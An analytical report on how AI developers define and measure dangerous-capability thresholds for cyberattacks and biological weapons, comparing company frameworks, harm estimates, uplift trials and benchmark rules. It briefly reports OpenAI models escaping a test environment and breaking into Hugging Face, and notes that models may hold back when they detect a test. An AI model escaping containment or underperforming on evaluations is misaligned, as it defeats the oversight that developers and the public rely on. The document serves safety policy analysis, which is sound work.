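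They then estimate how much harm Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add if anyone could use it. They assume that it would lead to 16 million more password-theft attempts, a 20% increase, and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. For attacks on large companies, they assume that 60% of the added attempts would succeed, because the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 out of 10 tries.

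| Type of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Harm the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud, common malware, ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The exposure factor then gives a different total for each way of releasing the model:

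| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

The paper calculates how strict safeguards must be by dividing the tolerable harm by the harm under public access. With the $1 billion figure from the statutes, this is $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion, or about 1.5%, so safeguards would have to eliminate about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access. If the true cost of cybercrime were $100 billion, the allowed share would rise to about 7%, and at $1 trillion it would fall to about 0.7%.

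Anterola and colleagues call these figures illustrative because they chose most of the inputs themselves. They picked the numbers for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They had no measurements to support the exposure factors, including the ones that make vetted access look safe. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation, but they got 8.4% when they multiplied estimated success rates for each stage of an attack.

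The model also leaves out the benefits of AI to defenders. Even if these canceled all the added harm from mass fraud and attacks on small firms, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. Because of this omission, the authors are confident only that the harm from public access to such an AI model exceeds $1 billion a year.

But the calculation could also understate the harm, because it counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible and assumes that existing attackers become no more successful. If the 12% success rate applied to all 96 million password-theft attempts, the added harm from that type of attack alone would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

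A larger difficulty is that the result hardly depends on the model's capability. The paper calculates that a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm under public access. That model and Mythos Preview would both far exceed a $1 billion limit, so the limit cannot be used to decide where between them to set a capability threshold.

The choice of limit matters far more. If the developer used OpenAI's definition of severe harm and read "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, even a freely downloadable Mythos Preview would fall within the limit.

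The paper sets its proposed cyber threshold without using the dollar figures. A model reaches the threshold if it completes the whole simulated attack at least some of the time within a fixed computing budget. Earlier models never did, GPT-5.5 did in 2 of 10 tries, and the paper treats this change as enough reason for stronger safeguards. To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success in any number of runs is enough to meet that requirement.

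#### A yearly total and a single incident

The paper acknowledges another flaw in the comparison with $1 billion. Its model adds up a year's harm from millions of attacks, while SB 53 concerns a single incident. Two million thefts of $10,000 each would cost $20 billion, but none would come near the law's threshold. The two figures also cover different things, since the $500 billion includes companies' spending on defense, while the law counts property damage.

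In the paper's own inputs, only two of the ten types of attack cost more than $1 billion on average: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and strategic attacks on a whole country, at $10 billion. Multiplying the added attempts by their chance of success gives 0.0024 extra successes a year for infrastructure and 0.00024 for strategic attacks, or about one extra billion-dollar incident every 380 years.

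Under the same assumptions, the model's yearly total is 68 times over the limit, but the chance of the kind of incident the law describes seems fairly remote, at 1 in 380 per year. Someone would still have to decide whether that chance is tolerable, and the statutory definition gives no number to compare it with.

### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the pathogen, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. They multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

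This structure explains why a model can be extremely knowledgeable and add little risk. Suppose a novice group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of preparing the pathogen. A chatbot that made the planning perfect would only double the group's overall chance of success. A tool that raised the chance of preparing the pathogen to 10% would multiply it by ten. The authors think laboratory work and practical skill are still the main obstacles, but that automated laboratories and biological design tools are reducing them.

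Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also make an attack look less likely than it is, because some stages offer several routes. If there are three independent ways to acquire a material and each has a 10% chance of working, a group that tries all three has about a 27% chance of getting it.

The formula has no numbers filled in because there is nothing to check them against. Companies report data breaches, researchers catalog software flaws, and testers can attack simulated networks, so bad estimates of cyber risk can be corrected. But sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole chain, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate how a novice would fare at each stage, but there is no record of attacks to test those estimates.

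The paper also identifies no test that could take the place of the simulated network attack. Such a test had to cover the whole process, have been validated by outsiders, and be one that current models had not already mastered. Models now do so well on questions about planning that the questions no longer distinguish between them. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts, but the test covers only part of the process.

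Anthropic's trials, in which people plan an attack with and without the model, come closest to covering all of it. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Evaluators judged the next version, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These results don't show a clear trend, because the trials were small, Anthropic reported no margins of error, and a model may hold back when it detects a test.

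The paper instead specifies how a future threshold would work. Experts would estimate how much a model improves a novice's chances at each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates thousands of times to reflect their uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the overall chance of success rose by more than a preset factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results, and if the improvement came mainly from the physical stages. Nobody has yet collected the estimates for those stages.

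Even a finished specification would not match California's SB 53, which covers an attack that kills 51 people. The specification targets attacks that cause mass casualties because the companies' own thresholds do. A model could therefore stay below the biological threshold while giving significant help with attacks that California already classes as catastrophic.

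## Deciding whose abilities count: novices, experts and states

Most companies' biological thresholds are based on how much a model helps novices. A developer that instead measured how much it helps trained scientists or a government laboratory might reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

Suppose a model can explain everything in a graduate virology course and diagnose common laboratory mistakes. It would help a chemistry graduate who has never worked with viruses a great deal, save a virologist some time, and add almost nothing to a state program with fifty virologists on staff. This model could cross a threshold for novices and stay far below one for experts. Conversely, software that designs new proteins might be a major advance for a specialist but useless to someone who can't turn the design into a physical sample.

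### Numbers, resources and harm

There are many novices but they nearly always fail, while states rarely fail but are few and seldom try. This table uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

| Group | Size | Chance that one tries in a year | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success that AI adds | Extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
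| Expert teams | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| State programs | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.001 |

In the first row, ten novices try each year and the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, which comes to one extra successful attack every 1,000 years on average.

The model leads to the same number of extra attacks from novices, expert teams and states, but it multiplies a novice's chance of success by 11, doubles an expert team's and raises a state's by only a tenth. A developer who looked for large improvements would notice the effect on novices but miss the extra attacks by states.

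The harm per attack also differs. If a novice's attack killed 1,000 people, an expert team's 100,000 and a state's 1 million, the model would add 1, 100 and 1,000 expected deaths per year, respectively. Novices, who gain the most from the model, would add the least harm. But this ranking depends on how often each group attempts an attack, the estimate with the least evidence. If the chance that a state attempts one were 1 in a million per year instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths added through states would fall from 1,000 to 1 per year.

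### How companies word their thresholds

The current thresholds come from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model helps "significantly" |
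| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Design and use a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | The model replaces a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful" help beyond what tools from 2021 offer |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat | The model "can enable" it |
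| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | Nobody, since the model runs the equipment | Complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel threat | No human intervention |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | Enough to create a "material risk" |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause harm on a severe scale | Enough to add expected harm on that scale |

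Anthropic explains in footnotes that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs, and that the specialists it means number in the hundreds. In May 2025, its highest threshold referred to "moderately resourced state programs" instead. Anthropic last reworded CB-2 in May 2026.

Google classifies actors by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic (in its CB-1 threshold) classify them by training. A biologist with a doctorate who works alone on a small budget counts as an expert under OpenAI's framework but as a low-resourced actor under Google's. Google also has no separate threshold for helping experts or states.

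Companies also disagree about which kind of help is worse. Microsoft's thresholds, as of May 2025, put two abilities in the top tier: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person to produce and deliver a known one. OpenAI puts help with known threats one tier lower, however little training the person has. The difference matters because OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its top tier, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

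Defining the actor leaves open how many such people a model must help to reach the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10 million people have the relevant background, that could mean 1,000 potential attackers or 10 million. OpenAI may settle this in its planned rewrite of the framework.

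### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, compared the thresholds of six member companies. It found slight variations on one question, which was whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum's members and outside biosafety experts fully agreed only on this threshold, although several companies also had thresholds for enabling experts.

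The Forum left "significantly" undefined and suggested that companies agree on a meaning. It also advised them to use the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, because a novice with excellent information may still lack a laboratory and dangerous materials.

The Forum recommends testing models on the steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck, such as acquiring materials, fixing failed protocols and releasing the agent. Uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the model, suit questions about novices. Biosafety experts can judge whether a model generates plausible new ideas. The Forum doubts that any single test can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows what combination of tests would be enough.

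### What a laboratory trial found about novices

The strongest published evidence on novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial run between June and August 2025 and published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material, using either AI models or the internet alone.

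About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core process, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but chance could plausibly explain even that gap. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

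The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models transformed what novices could do in a laboratory, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would have needed about 300 people in each group, and they had about 77. The plausible range of effects includes the factor of 2 that Anthropic treated as a warning sign in its own planning trials.

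The results are much weaker evidence about 2026 models, which are far more capable and can work through longer tasks on their own. People have also had another year to learn how to use them. And a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than the trial lasted. For its 2025 threshold, Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models.

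### Whether experts and states matter more

One reason to focus on novices is that there are many of them. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its novice scenario involves many people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's safeguards across many requests. Expert teams and states also have less to gain, since they can already hire specialists. Google expects actors with low to medium resources to benefit most.

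In tests in June 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5 model gave more help on chemistry tasks to people with more expertise, which supports the case for counting experts' abilities. This makes sense if novices fail at many steps and experts at only a few. Removing one obstacle may leave a novice stuck at the next, while an expert team might have needed help only with that one. Experts could also try to make new chemical agents, which might do far more harm than known ones.

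Those who focus on novices can reply that experts need help less often, and that the same tests found that non-experts benefited compared with people who had only the internet. But the distinction between novices and experts weakens if a model can supply the expertise that novices lack.

Anthropic ran a trial using a harmless counterpart to weapons work. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

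The exercise had only six teams, all of which used AI, so it can't show how much of an advantage the specialists would have had without it. If the finding holds, though, the main danger may be that a model raises more teams to expert level, rather than that it improves existing expert teams. In the invented example above, suppose the model raised 9,000 additional teams from almost no chance of success to the experts' 2%. If they tried as often as the original 1,000 teams, they would add 0.018 attacks per year, 18 times as many as the model adds by helping the original teams.

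States raise a different problem, because they might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Anthropic said in June that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, but that it did not think such states were prioritizing this. Google justifies its recommended security for biology partly by saying that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal a model. That reasoning works only if the states that could steal one would gain little from it. A company that doubts this also needs a threshold for states, with security strong enough to match it.

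### What the 2026 system cards concluded

Anthropic announces its conclusions in system cards, the reports published with its major models. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, using the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but treated the model as having crossed it and applied the corresponding protections. Part of its evidence was that the model could save even experts substantial time, which is not the same as enabling a novice to succeed.

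Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, so it could not replace most world-class experts. But Anthropic thought the model could speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

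A model can make an expert team considerably more dangerous without crossing CB-2, because the threshold requires it to substitute for a leading specialist. Anthropic evidently saw this gap, since it added classifiers that restrict Fable 5's use for frontier biology research even though it had judged that the model fell short of the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites this decision in arguing for warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, which would let outsiders see what evidence prompts extra protection.

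Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models:

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | treated as crossed | not crossed, but a much less clear judgment |
| Claude Opus 5, July | treated as crossed | not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | crossed | not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

In September, Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It also treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In June, it had described Claude Sonnet 5 as giving limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

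An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but criticized the evidence. Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a test of RNA sequence design, the reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent organization to check its biological and chemical conclusions.

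OpenAI has partly dealt with the question of whose abilities count by choosing who can use a model. On October 30, 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the biology model refused 9.4% of questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, while Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High, not Critical, and offers it only to organizations it has approved. This vetting keeps out most novices, but it admits many trained biologists, the group whose potential misuse the Critical threshold addresses.

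## Choosing between descriptions and measurable criteria

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe their biological thresholds in words, so someone has to judge whether a model fits the description. A developer could instead name a test and a score that counts as crossing the threshold. The choice depends on whether the criterion tracks the danger, whether an outsider can check it, how easily a company can get the answer it wants, and how soon the criterion goes out of date. Cyberattacks are the best case for comparing the two approaches, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network, and biology has no safe equivalent.

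### Two ways of wording a cyber threshold

Google defines its cyber threshold by the expected harm. A model crosses it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what the model can do. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches the Critical threshold if, with tools but without human intervention, it can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack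 on a hardened target given only a general goal.

Google's wording is closer to what people care about. If a new model found flaws in common software twice as fast as human experts, and software makers used it to fix those flaws within a day, OpenAI would probably have to rate the model High, while Google could reasonably conclude that expected harm had not risen. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's.

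But an outsider can hardly check Google's conclusion. Doing so would require estimating how many attacks would succeed with and without the AI model and how much each would cost, and most of the inputs to the expected-harm model for cyberattacks were guesses. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, it described a cyber ability that worried it but said the exact threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability and introduced safeguards and a program for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, but this triggered no requirement in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic was free to restrict the model but had not published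 a commitment to do so.

### Phrases that two assessors could read differently

Several phrases in these thresholds have at least two defensible readings.

| Phrase | Reading that catches more models | Reading that catches fewer |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficient uplift" (Google) | A measurable rise in successful attacks | A rise large enough to cause severe harm on its own |
| "reasonably hardened" (OpenAI, High) | A company network with current security patches | A bank with a security team on watch day and night |
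| "many" (OpenAI, Critical) | A dozen systems | Most of the systems tested |
| "all severity levels" (OpenAI, Critical) | Some minor flaws and some serious ones | Also the gravest flaws, which give control of the whole operating system |
| "without human intervention" (OpenAI, Critical) | Nobody guides the attack | Nobody restarts the model or sets up its tools either |

Suppose a model breaks into 12 of 40 well-maintained systems at hospitals, banks and power companies. An engineer restarts it twice after crashes, and it never gains full control of an operating system. Two assessors could disagree about whether this is Critical, and both could quote OpenAI's text in support.

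A similar question arose in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, asked outside experts whether the models had reached the Critical threshold. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading they had. But he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the threshold might require a more serious class of flaw than those the models used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this.

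OpenAI has since described Critical in looser terms. When it announced in September that its Astra model had crossed the threshold, its *Path to Astra* said the model could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description leaves out the severity levels, and a model that needed occasional human help could satisfy it. OpenAI may only have been simplifying for general readers, but outsiders can't tell which version its assessors applied.

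The High threshold has the same problem. AI Lab Watch called it "pretty vague" and objected to the requirement of "automating" attacks, since a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work. But OpenAI's wording is "including by automating", which suggests that other ways of removing a bottleneck would count. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that in a later warning about upcoming models, OpenAI used High to mean that a model could "assist with" complex intrusions, which is a much lower bar.

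A vague description can be useful because it can cover an attack method that nobody had thought of when the company wrote it, whereas a test covers only what its designers put in. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing.

But descriptions go out of date too. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that if one took its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "at face value", many models already gave "significant help". It considered this reading too literal to reflect the risk it had in mind, and reworded the threshold in May.

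### Benchmark scores as thresholds

Among the companies METR compared, xAI and Magic rely much more than most on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). xAI outlines quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize", while Magic gives illustrative capability levels and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

The main argument for measurable criteria is that anyone with the model and the benchmark can check a score. The main argument against them is that models improve quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. If a developer had set its threshold at 60% in August, more than double GPT-5's score, a model would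 have crossed it by November.

The best models now score about 93% on another benchmark, Cybench, so it no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. A developer then needs a harder test and has to decide again which score on it is dangerous.

Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. In CyberGym, models try to reproduce attacks on real, known software flaws. Anterola and colleagues give a top success rate of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks, but OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing setup. Some of the gap may exist because GPT-5.5 is a newer model. Still, a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless the developer also specified the tasks and the setup.

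A company could get a low score on purpose, by picking the harder version or giving the model poor tools, or by accident. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) records that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. The page also shows why companies hesitate to write particular tests into a policy. Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, then had to report a possible lapse because its policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

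Even a good match between benchmark scores and risk ratings is weak evidence that the scores measure danger. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber, без участия человека находящую уязвимости*, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, scored 32.1% on the ExploitGym benchmark. Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5%, and OpenAI rated both Critical. A cut-off between 32.1% and 42.4% would reproduce all three ratings, but a cut-off chosen now to fit those ratings would only reflect OpenAI's judgment.

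### A completed network attack as the threshold

Anterola and colleagues base their cyber threshold on the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They argue that any model that completes the attack at least some of the time, using at most 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), should trigger stronger safeguards. They note that the test has not yet been independently replicated.

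Some thresholds count any success at all, because the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is easy to see, and nobody has to defend a figure such as 5% or 10% against a company that prefers 15%.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
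| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The paper supports its numerical threshold by noting that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each recognized a meaningful change when the first completions appeared. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, when the model averaged about 11 steps and never finished. OpenAI's worded threshold took effect two months before the numerical one would have. That delay is tolerable for a minimum that companies may exceed, which is this threshold's purpose, but the numerical threshold would be a poor replacement for OpenAI's own rule.

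Results also depend on the token budget. Models completed up to 59% more of the attack when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. A model that fails every run at 100 million might succeed at a billion, and a well-funded criminal group would not stop at the testers' limit. A fixed budget lets testers compare models, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

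#### Does the rule guard against one lucky run?

For this purpose, Anterola and colleagues chose the rule that the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero. This gives no such protection, because a single success meets the rule. The interval is the range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well, about 3% to 56% for 2 completions in 10 runs.

With their method, known as the Clopper–Pearson or exact interval, the lower end after one success in *n* runs is

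*1 − 0.975^(1/n)*

at the usual 95% confidence level. That comes to 0.25% for one success in 10 runs and 0.0025% for one in 1,000. It is never zero, because a model with no chance of success would never have succeeded.

A single success proves that a model can complete the attack, but protection against luck is still needed because chance affects whether a success occurs during testing. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 10 runs and a 99% chance in 100 runs. A developer that wants to avoid triggering safeguards therefore has a reason to run few tests. Under the proposed rule, developers would fix the number of runs in advance. This would stop them from ending tests early when the results suit them, but not from planning too few runs.

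A stricter version could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 5%. That takes three successes in 10 runs, so Mythos Preview would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not. This would guard against a lucky run but miss a model that the threshold was meant to catch.

A better rule for safety would require safeguards unless the *upper* end of the confidence interval is below 5%. Ten failures in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, so the data don't support the paper's estimate of "< 0.05" for three of the models that never finished. Showing that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time would take 72 runs without a success. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those runs would cost $72,000, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models.

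Two models had crossed this threshold by April 2026, so it can't rank later models. Anterola and colleagues propose higher thresholds for finding flaws in real software and for intrusions against hardened targets. Their wording for intrusions again relies on "hardened", one of the words that made OpenAI's thresholds difficult to apply.

### Worded thresholds with numerical warnings

Most large developers combine the two methods. They describe the threshold in words, choose test scores as indicators, and set the scores low enough to give a warning before a model reaches the threshold.

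OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the real threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as trials with human experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, cited expert assessments as well as test results.

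Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches one, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it finds the model is still far away, it may change the alert threshold instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

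Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. OpenAI's framework does not specify one, as AI Lab Watch complained, even though OpenAI regards any test result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests that left a buffer of six times the computation used in training, so that a model somewhat larger than the one tested would still fall short of the dangerous ability.

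Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80, and that scores rise by 10 points each time the developer doubles the computation. A sixfold increase in computation is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so a warning that far ahead should come at a score of 54. The calculation works only if the developer knows how scores rise and which score is dangerous.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently make the predictions the buffer required. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need proper predictions later.

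Progress can look smooth or sudden depending on the indicator. On the simulated network attack, Anthropic's models went from no completions in 10 runs to six in 10 between February and April 2026, so a developer tracking only completions would have had no warning. The average number of steps rose from 11 in November to 16 in February and 22 in April, and a developer tracking it could have set its alert at 16.

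### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its own framework required, and the two sides disagreed about the structure of a table.

OpenAI's table lists the risks that each threshold creates and the safeguards that it triggers. For High cyber ability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) whenever OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally, with no further condition. But the risks column links the danger that a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring to High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

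OpenAI argued that the extra protections were required only when a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. This reading is reasonable if the safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it. The watchdog's reading is also reasonable, and simpler, because the requirement is unconditional. AI Lab Watch had pointed out the ambiguity when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, ten months before this dispute.

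The two readings differed in what OpenAI had to prove. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment. Under the watchdog's reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's limited autonomy, but it would have had to document the case and have the Safety Advisory Group assess it. Under its own reading, OpenAI did not have to make that case. It also made the exemption depend on an ability that it had placed among its "Research Categories", some of which it does not yet know how to measure rigorously.

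After the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models reportedly worked on their own for days, the Midas Project's founder argued that OpenAI could no longer claim that its models lacked autonomy. Nobody contested the High rating in the February dispute, so a benchmark would not have settled it. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute by stating the autonomy condition next to the safeguard, or by leaving it out of the table.

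## Choosing a baseline, and what to do when rivals are past the line

Two assessors can agree on what a threshold means and still disagree about whether a model crosses it, because they compare the model with different baselines. Suppose a group of novices has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a biological attack without AI, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with the best model anyone can already download. A company then finishes a model that would raise the chance to 1 in 8,000.

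| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is the group to succeed with the new model? | 1 in 8,000 |
| What does the model add to a world without AI? | It multiplies the chance by 12.5 |
| What does it add to a world that already has other models? | It multiplies the chance by 1.25 |

The company could accurately call this model either a serious danger or a small addition. The factor of 1.25 reflects the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, including rival and open models. This factor matters most for deciding whether to withhold the model, since withholding it would only return the chance to 1 in 10,000. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines needs the total chance, 1 in 8,000, whichever company is responsible for it. The factor of 12.5 shows how much AI as a whole has raised the danger from a known starting point.

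### Baselines in the current frameworks

Companies have made different choices, sometimes within the same document.

| Threshold | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | What its own researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cyber (High) | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not stated |
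| Anthropic, CB-2 | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, all misuse thresholds | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, 2025 outcome thresholds | Whatever else an attacker could use |

OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which dangers to track. One of its five tests is that a risk must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. The test considers who causes the harm, on what scale and at what cost, so a state's ability to make nerve agents doesn't rule out tracking a model that would let a novice make them.

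OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, while Anthropic's 2023 example for CB-2 includes GPT-4. Under that example, any help GPT-4 gave a weapons team counts as background. This probably matters little for CB-2, because GPT-4 could not replace a world-leading specialist, but it would matter more in a threshold for novices. Anthropic's novice threshold, CB-1, has no stated baseline, so it is unclear whether "significantly help" means more help than a search engine gives or more than another chatbot does.

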